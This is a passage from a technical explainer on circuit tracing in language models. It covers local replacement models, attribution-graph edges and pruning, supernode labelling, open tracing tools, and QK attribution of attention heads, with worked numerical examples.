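A model that disagrees with the original on half the test prompts can't explain a particular answer reliably. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators by which normalisation divides.
2. Compute the CLT features from the stored stream and use them to reconstruct every MLP output.
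3. Subtract each reconstruction from the true output. Add the difference back as a constant vector, the error term, at each layer and token position.
4. Keep the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their stored values.

| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for | Any prompt | One prompt |
| MLP outputs | Features only | Features plus stored errors |
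| Attention patterns | Recomputed | Fixed |
| Normalisation denominators | Recomputed | Fixed |
| Top token | Matched on 50% of the selected prompts | Always matches |

On the chosen prompt, all activations and logits of the local replacement model exactly match those of the original. This match is not evidence that the CLT is good because, as Shi and colleagues note, the error terms include whatever the transcoders miss. A CLT with no active features would match just as perfectly, because the error terms would contain every MLP output in full. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The match also doesn't show how closely the two models respond to the same perturbation, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

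The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An error node is a stored constant with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to it ends there. In one example, someone scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT had probably been trained on little text of this kind.

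### The edge weight

With everything else fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · Σₗ (dₛˡ)ᵀ Jₗ eₜ

with the sum running over all layers l from that of s up to the last one before t. Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛˡ is the decoder vector with which s contributes to the MLP output of layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The matrix Jₗ is a Jacobian, which describes how a change in the stream at one place affects the stream at another. In this case it connects the stream at the position of s, after layer l, with the stream at the position of t, where t takes its input.

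Because the MLP outputs are held constant, a change can only travel along the residual stream or through the heads' value and output matrices. Jₗ is therefore a sum over paths, like the path expansion for attention-only models. A step along the stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the fixed attention weight. The fixed normalisation denominators only rescale the result. If s and t are at different positions, every path between them passes through at least one head. The edge includes the information those heads carry, but not why they attend to those positions.

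For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces the activation and decoder. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the computation needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

The sum follows from the way the stream is built. The pre-activation of t is

hₜ = eₜ · x

where x is the stream vector that t takes as its input. In the local replacement model, x is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, the active features in earlier layers and the error terms, each carried forward by fixed linear steps. As with neurons, the dot product splits into one term per node, and each term is an edge:

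hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

If a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant that belongs to none of these nodes. When t is active, JumpReLU passes hₜ on unchanged, so the edges also sum to t's activation.

An edge measures only the direct effect of one node on another. Indirect effects appear as longer paths, and they can matter more. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how Alibaba's open model Qwen3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". They found features for "accountant", the word that fits after "an". Amplifying such features made the right article more likely, but much less when they froze all other features. The influence therefore runs partly through features in between, which promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe the direct effects in their graphs as exact, but only for the given attention patterns and normalisation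 denominators.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and there is no attention or normalisation, so J leaves every vector unchanged. A target feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and a threshold of 2.5. It receives input from two source features and an error node.

| Node | Activation | Decoder | Vector added to the stream | Edge to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
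| Source 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Source 2 | 1 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Error | – | – | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Total | | | (2.9, 0.8) | 3.3 |

Calculating the pre-activation directly from the stream gives the same result, 2.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.3. This is above the threshold, so the target's activation is also 3.3. The edge from source 1 accounts for 2.0 of it and the edge from source 2 for 1.0. The next table shows what happens if we change the inputs.

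| Change | New pre-activation | New activation | Drop expected from the edges | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve source 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove the error | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Remove source 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Remove source 2 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Remove both sources | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The edges predict the drop correctly as long as the target stays above its threshold. Removing either source silences the target, so each removal causes a drop of 3.3, even though one edge is twice as large as the other. The edges add up exactly on this prompt, but they don't predict the effects of these removals. With a threshold of zero, they would have predicted every row correctly.

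In a real model, even the new pre-activation can differ from the prediction, because the graph treats attention patterns, normalisation scales and transcoder errors as constants. Removing a source may change where later heads attend and how much normalisation rescales the residual stream. It also changes the input to later MLPs, and the transcoder's error on the new input will generally differ from the error stored for the original input.

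The threshold can also hide a cause completely. Suppose a third source had an edge of −1.0 to the target. The pre-activation would then be 2.3, the target would be inactive, and the graph would contain neither the target nor the edge that made it inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To find the suppressed features, they compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined the features that were active for at least one of the two names. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they must first suspect that it matters.

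### Extensions to images

In 2026, two teams applied the method to models that work with images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which answers questions about pictures, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. A separate network converts each picture into 256 image tokens, and a 34-layer transformer processes these together with the text. The team trained one transcoder per layer and allowed 48 active features per token. Image tokens in this model can attend to one another in both directions, so an edge can run from a later image position back to an earlier one. The graph still has no loops because edges only lead to later layers.

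One graph concerned a picture of a hand with six fingers, which the model said had five. The graph contained no feature for six, but it showed a path from the image tokens through features for hands and the number five to the answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting, though the image network may also have failed to pass on the sixth finger. They report only how well the transcoders fit each layer, so it isn't clear how often the model would give the same answers with all its MLPs replaced. They also ran their interventions, such as swapping features for Mars with features for Earth, on the model with transcoders in place, so the original model might respond differently.

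*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over several steps, here four. The first 19 of its 57 blocks process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The team built its graphs from 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, and gave each transcoder the current step number as an extra input. Without this input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

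The local replacement model works as in a language model, but each graph explains a single feature at one position and step, such as a feature for a cat's eyes. The graph doesn't explain the finished picture, which also depends on blocks without transcoders. The edges sum to the target's pre-activation minus a constant made up of bias terms and other contributions that don't depend on the input. For targets in the image stream, features accounted for 46 per cent of this sum after pruning, so more than half of a feature's input can lack an interpretable source even when the edges add up exactly. Error nodes accounted for 30 per cent, including contributions from features that the search had not traced further, and the input embeddings for 12 per cent. The rest was lost to thresholds and pruning. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84 per cent.

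The graphs were still accurate enough for some predictions. Averaged over 20 image features, text nodes supplied 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the last. If these figures are right, changing the text features should affect the image only in the early steps. Mazur and colleagues found that suppressing text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

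## Pruning and reading an attribution graph

Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to read, and many of its nodes have almost no effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and remove the lowest-ranked ones. With the default settings, this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

### Ranking nodes by influence

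The procedure uses a matrix A, in which each row lists the inputs of one node:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the influence matrix B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Take the rows of B that belong to output tokens and average them, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The result is every node's influence on the output.
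5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they hold 80 per cent of the total.
6. In the smaller graph, score each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it leads to. Keep the edges that together hold 98 per cent of the total.

A contains the direct connections, A² the paths of two edges, A³ the paths of three, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it, and B adds up the strengths of all the paths between two nodes. The series has finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

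In a made-up graph, a feature f receives 0.75 of its input from a token and 0.25 from an error node. The output receives 0.6 of its input from f, 0.2 from the token and 0.2 from the error node.

| Node | Direct influence | Influence through f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Feature f | 0.6 | – | 0.60 |
| Error node | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.35 |

The influences of the token and the error node add up to 1, because every path traced back from the output ends at one of them. The influence of f overlaps with theirs, so the three influences add up to 1.6. The token and f account for 1.25 of this total, or 78 per cent, so a threshold of 80 per cent keeps them and removes the error node.

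Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size that still contained the important paths, and they call these thresholds arbitrary. For longer prompts, they can also avoid computing the full graph by building it backwards from the output and expanding only the most influential nodes found so far.

Taking absolute values discards the difference between raising and lowering a target. Suppose a target receives +3, −3 and +1 from three sources. The first two cancel, leaving a pre-activation of 1. After normalisation, however, the first two sources each have 43 per cent of the influence and the third has 14, so pruning might keep the pair that cancels and drop the third. If a node raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, both paths add to its influence. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid this, but would also leave inhibition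 out of the ranking. Influence therefore measures only importance, and a reader has to go back to the signed edges to see what a node does. It measures importance fairly well. On 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. It is 0.65 in the example.

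The completeness score looks at one node at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the example, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, while f has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.75:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6 ≈ 0.78

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because the edge from f to the output counts in full, even though a quarter of f's own input comes from an error node. This score is unrelated to the completeness that Wang and colleagues tested by removing heads.

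In a pruned graph, removed nodes count as errors. If pruning removed f from the example, only the token's direct edge would remain and both scores would fall to 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues took one graph, for a prompt about the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group", and pruned it at several thresholds.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
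| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

All four rows describe the same prompt. More generally, the team reports that removing nine out of ten nodes lowers completeness by only about 20 per cent.

A graph can also be smaller because its transcoders activate fewer features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, compared this approach with pruning in GPT-2. At the same final graph size, using only one of the two methods gave worse replacement scores than using both. The review recommends training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning the rest.

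### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

The scores also let us compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features for each type of transcoder.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, an analogy between capitals |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | One prompt, which ends in "telephone" |
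| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | The same "telephone" prompt |

Each figure comes from a single example graph, so the size of the gap could be quite different on other prompts. The direction of the gap is better established, because switching to cross-layer transcoders improved average scores over a larger set of prompts more than any other change the team tried. Lindsey and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with similar numbers of parameters, but they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

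On the "telephone" prompt, completeness is almost the same for both types, but the replacement scores differ widely. Path length may explain this. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or tokens, a path of two steps retains 0.8² = 64 per cent of the influence and a path of four steps only 41 per cent. Long paths also break easily, because a single missing feature stops a researcher from tracing further back.

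But a shorter path is an improvement only if the model also uses it. In the Copenhagen example from the previous section, the cross-layer graph leaves out the interaction between the features for the city and the country, which the model may use to produce "Denmark".

A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the transcoders match the model more closely either. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 further, to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

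### Reading the acronym graph

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To read it, researchers label the features, group those with similar roles and follow the strongest paths. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a prompt about an invented organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with the single token "DAG".

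Features near the network's input and output are the easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, are active on a particular word or a few related ones. Output features, common in late layers, raise the logits of particular tokens, and researchers give them labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label one, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph.

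Feature labels can easily be wrong. In a graph for adding two numbers, one feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Such sums end in 5, so a 5 followed in the example texts, and the researchers at first thought the feature stood for any sum ending in 5. They could check labels for addition features by plotting each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. No such list of cases exists for features about refusals or famous people.

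Several features in the acronym graph have almost the same role. Three are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different spellings and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as a unit. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

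Feature splitting makes such groups necessary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. Features from larger CLTs were even more specialised.

The edge from one supernode to another is a weighted average of the share of input that each member of the target group receives from the source group. Each member is weighted by the share of its input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose one member receives all its input from outside the group, including 0.6 from the source group. Another receives half its input from the first member and the other half from outside the group, including 0.3 from the source group. The edge is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.5.

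The simplified acronym graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter.

| Word | Features it promotes | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | Say D in first place | "Say DA_", then "say DAG" |
| "Analytics" | Say A in second place | "Say DA_", then "say DAG" |
| "Group" | Say G in last place | "Say DAG" |

Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the features for single letters are active. These features promote "say DAG", which raises the logit of the correct token. Every group of features also has a direct edge to this logit, which represents information that the heads copy without passing it through another feature. Two other groups, one for being inside an acronym and one for an N at the start of an acronym, also promote the correct token.

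"National" barely affects the logit, even though its initial is already in the prompt and the model must not repeat it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influences where the heads attend, which the graph leaves out. The graph therefore explains how the model puts the three letters together, but not how the heads find the right words. When the team suppressed the features for each word, the features for its letter weakened, as the graph had predicted.

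### Automating labels and groups

Grouping features by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Later attempts use other information about the features.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to several related prompts. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five similar sentences about concepts such as Texas and Austin. Fixed rules then use the tokens where each feature is most active to assign it one of four roles, and merge features with the same role and name. On the original prompt, one feature in Gemma 2 2B looked like a detector for the word "is". On the other prompts, it was most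 active on the word before "capital", whether that was "is", "the" or "as", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

Their method sorted 458 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made graph for the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30. These scores depend on which features a graph includes, not on how they are grouped, so they don't show that the automated groups are better. Birardi and Paulo also ran a more informative test, an intervention that used the groups to steer the model from another state's capital to Austin. The automated groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38. The two therefore worked about equally well, although the human graph used far fewer features.

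Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their attribution profiles. A profile records how much each token in the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output token. For every pair of neurons, the method computes the similarity of their inputs and of their outputs, replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

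similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

This prevents neurons with opposite effects from ending up in one group. Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.3. Their ordinary mean would be 0.3, but here the output similarity, b, is set to zero, which makes the combined similarity zero. With 64 groups of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0.0 per cent of pairs within a group had output effects that were all opposite, compared with 10.3 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

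Arora and colleagues also compared a language model's descriptions with those of a human expert, for eight groups of neurons that researchers had assembled by hand. They scored each description by how well another model could predict the neurons' profiles from it. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The comparison gave the language model an advantage, because it used only the best-scoring of the model's 20 descriptions of each group.

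The simplest method groups features using only their descriptions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, for 97 of 100 similar questions.

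Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's one member from ten features. It was right 81 per cent of the time when the method had grouped only the 50 most influential features, and 67 per cent of the time for the human groups. But groups whose members have similar descriptions score better on this test, and the method groups features by their descriptions. Human readers also consider the features' connections, layers and token positions, which the method ignores. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

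These methods are good enough to find prompts worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues had their method annotate 1,000 graphs for passages from Wikipedia, and another language model selected ten for review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that follows "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water.

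### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make such graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library that two participants in its fellowship programme had developed, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025). It computes and prunes graphs, displays them in a browser and lets researchers change the activations of features. The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for these models:

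| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | Yes |

By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps 80 per cent of the influence for nodes and 98 per cent for edges, the same shares as Ameisen and colleagues. Gemma 2 2B runs on a processor with 15 gigabytes of memory, which some online services offer for free. Gemma 3 needs a slower, experimental version of the software. Version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is a copy that another developer maintains.

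Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, offers the same kind of graph without installation. Users can label nodes, group them into supernodes and share the result. For Gemma 2 2B, they can also test the effect of changing a feature. EleutherAI, a research group, has released a separate library called Attribute, which supports cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues have published their code for tracing circuits of neurons without transcoders.

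### Missing causes and selective diagrams

Error nodes can make a graph useless, as with the scrambled malware request in the previous section. Pruning doesn't help because it keeps influential error nodes, which have no inputs to trace. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes obscure the important circuits in many cases. This failure can at least be detected, since a graph whose influence comes mostly from error nodes has a low replacement score.

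A missing inactive feature leaves no such trace. For a question about Michael Jordan, the graph contains a path from the name to basketball. It omits the suppressed "can't answer" features described in the previous section, although the model answers partly because they are suppressed. Both scores could still be perfect, because they count only the inputs of nodes that are in the graph.

To find suppressed features without comparing against a second prompt, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active. This would miss any feature that two active features can each suppress on their own. Lindsey and colleagues still list the search for important suppressive edges as an open problem.

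Manual grouping introduces choices that a reader of the finished diagram can't see. The three "Digital" features belong together only because the prompt calls for a first letter, and in a graph about electronics they might be better kept apart. In a graph for the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group because it was active on his name in the prompt, but the label doesn't show that the feature is more strongly active on the word "synergy".

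They also leave out parts of the graph that they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features for recognising a maths problem, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining diagram explains. The human-made graph for the Dallas prompt has a replacement score of 0.30, so 70 per cent of the influence on the output passes through features outside the diagram or comes from error nodes. Some of that influence could belong to a different explanation. On a similar prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also takes shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. A diagram with only the first route would overstate how much the model depends on the intermediate step.

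## Attention: what frozen patterns leave out

The acronym graph didn't show why the heads attended to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Freezing the attention patterns makes such a graph linear, but the graph then includes only each head's output-value (OV) part, which copies information, and not the query-key (QK) part, which chooses the positions to copy from.

For someone tracing a circuit, the QK part of attention is arguably harder to interpret than the OV part. Learned features make the copied content readable, but a plotted attention pattern shows only where a head attended, not why. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) takes the opposite view, describing the QK part as already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV part as opaque.

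### Two graphs without the deciding step

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts for which the main thing to explain is why an attention head attends to one position and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head could do this by matching the second "Aunt" to the first and copying the name that followed, as in the "Mrs Dursley" example.

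The original attribution graph has a strong direct edge from the "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit. A head that attended to the most recent name would produce the same edge. If the features for "the previous token was Aunt" affect the answer only through the attention key, they have no path to it in a graph with frozen patterns, so pruning removes them.

The other prompt asks "In what year did World War II end?" and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, an edge runs from the "B" features on the option's letter to the "B" logit, sometimes through "say B" features. A model that had guessed "B" could have the same edge. The task is to choose an option, but the graph shows only what happens after the choice.

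### Writing a score as a sum over feature pairs

The remedy that Kamath and colleagues propose, QK attribution, explains the attention score, which is the number a head computes for two positions before the softmax. They train SAEs on the residual stream, so that the stream at the query position is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ plus a remainder r, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features cⱼuⱼ plus a remainder r′. Here a and c are activations, u is a feature's direction, and the remainders hold the SAE's constant offset and its error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

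score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ) / √d + terms that contain r or r′

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and d is the dimension of its query vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the factor after the activations depends only on the weights. This factor is a virtual weight for a pair of features, and the pair contributes nothing unless both are active.

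One example is a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary". Kamath and colleagues found two kinds of pairs that raise the score between the second "Mary" and "Sue". The numbers below are made up. Activations are in brackets, and the remainders are left out.

| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" (1.5) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
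| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

The score is 4.4. Removing the query feature "Mary" lowers it by 3.4, and removing the key feature "token after Mary" lowers it by 3.0. Removing both lowers it by only 3.4, because they share the largest term. The contributions of feature pairs add up exactly to the score, but the effects of removing single features don't.

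In the real model, the cross terms were also weak, so the head combined at least two separate matches. Other matches included one between the constant offset on the query side and general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

The formula needs adjusting for the many models that use rotary position embeddings. These make the query and key transformations depend on position, so the attention score contains positional information that is absent from the residual stream.

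### Assigning heads to edges

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so a researcher first has to know which heads carry a given edge. Those heads are hard to compute in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers. At each layer, a path can pass through any one of the heads or bypass the layer. With twelve heads per layer, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible routes across five layers, not counting the different positions a route could pass through.

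Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using the SAE features of every layer as nodes and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge is then the sum of a part that travels along the stream, a part that passes through the MLP and a part for each head in that one layer. The part for head h is its head loading:

loadingₕ = aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) · Aₕ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their decoder vectors, and Aₕ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. A head has a small loading when Aₕ is small, even if its OV part strongly connects the two features.

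This choice gives up one advantage of transcoders, because attributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team also tried adding features for the attention outputs to a transcoder graph, but errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the attributions.

### Names, opposites and correct answers

For "Aunt Sally", the loadings pointed to a small set of heads between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggested that these heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts or uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys, but not the values, in 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. The heads could still have copied "Sally" in full if they had attended to it, but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted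 generic names for aunts.

The experiment needed so many heads partly because other heads seem to compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When the team froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

They also found that nearly all the strong edges from "Aunt" to the first "Sally" pass through the same few heads, in which query features for first names match key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". But this account leaves out position and doesn't explain how a head would pick the nearest title if the text contained several.

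An induction head can match words by sound as well as by exact repetition. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting heads, to examine one in the Haiku model that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV part then copies the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

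Another set of heads turns "small" into "large" when Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is". Query-side features for "opposite" contribute to these heads' attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, the model began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing key-side features for adjectives had a similar but weaker effect.

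On the World War II question, the important key-side feature is one for "correct answer", which is active on the tokens of option B. It raises the attention score when paired with the constant offset on the query side, and raises it more when paired with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues report validating this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and injecting it into A or C. Negative pairs can also matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used 129 questions to study a pair that can draw attention away from the right option.

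The explanation still does not show how the model knows the date. The "correct answer" feature receives input from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the connections from other tokens.

There is also evidence that this can't be the general mechanism. If the options come before the question, their tokens can't contain information about which one is correct, because tokens can't attend to later ones. Yet *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 91.8 per cent of a set of science questions correctly in this order, and 98.6 per cent in the usual order. In three combinations of Llama model and question type, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both orders.

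The post concedes that the same heads could use different features in each case. Luger and colleagues' findings make this more plausible, at least for Haiku. The texts that most activated one answer-selection head contained no multiple-choice questions. The head copied whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment task, using different features for each kind of task. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Neither study shows which pair of features would select the right option when the question comes last.

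### Heads that check a statement

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both attribution graphs, the features that led to the answer received input from similar features on "banana", but the graphs differed in which attention heads carried the edges.

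One group of heads, called concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another, called discordance heads, does so when they don't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while "red" has the opposite effects. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention as predicted and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

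The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently by detecting numbers five apart. The loadings show the difference between the two groups, which the feature graph would hide because it adds up all heads.

### Too many pairs

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses SAEs with 24,576 features, which form about 604 million pairs. It narrows these to 10,000 candidates before looking for the important ones. On a single prompt, only active features matter, but 100 active features at each of two positions still form 10,000 pairs per head.

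A short list of feature pairs is useful only if a few pairs account for most of the attention score. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that attention split into a few terms only when at least one of the feature pairs of interest was present. In heads from the indirect-object circuit of Pythia, an open model, the split generally became sparser during training. Another approach groups features first. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a query into a few low-dimensional parts, such as one for an item's place in a list and one for the word itself, and measures how much of the score they leave unexplained. If the parts overlap, the result depends on which one the researcher removes first.

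### Positions that compete

A position's attention weight depends on its score relative to the scores of other positions. Suppose "Sue" in the earlier example has a score of 4.4 and the only other position has a score of 2.4. "Sue" then gets a weight of 0.88. Removing the query feature "Mary" lowers the score of "Sue" to 1.0 and its weight to 0.20 if the other score stays the same. But if "Mary" also contributed 3.4 to the other position's score, removing it would lower both scores equally and the weight would stay at 0.88.

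What the head copies from each position matters too. Let gₖ be the amount by which the content at position k would raise some target if the head attended only there, so that the head's actual contribution is S = Σₖ Aₖgₖ. The softmax derivative that *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses then simplifies to

∂S/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (gⱼ − S)

Raising the score sⱼ therefore increases the target only if position j contributes more to it than the head's current average. This measure is a gradient, so it also fails when attention is saturated.

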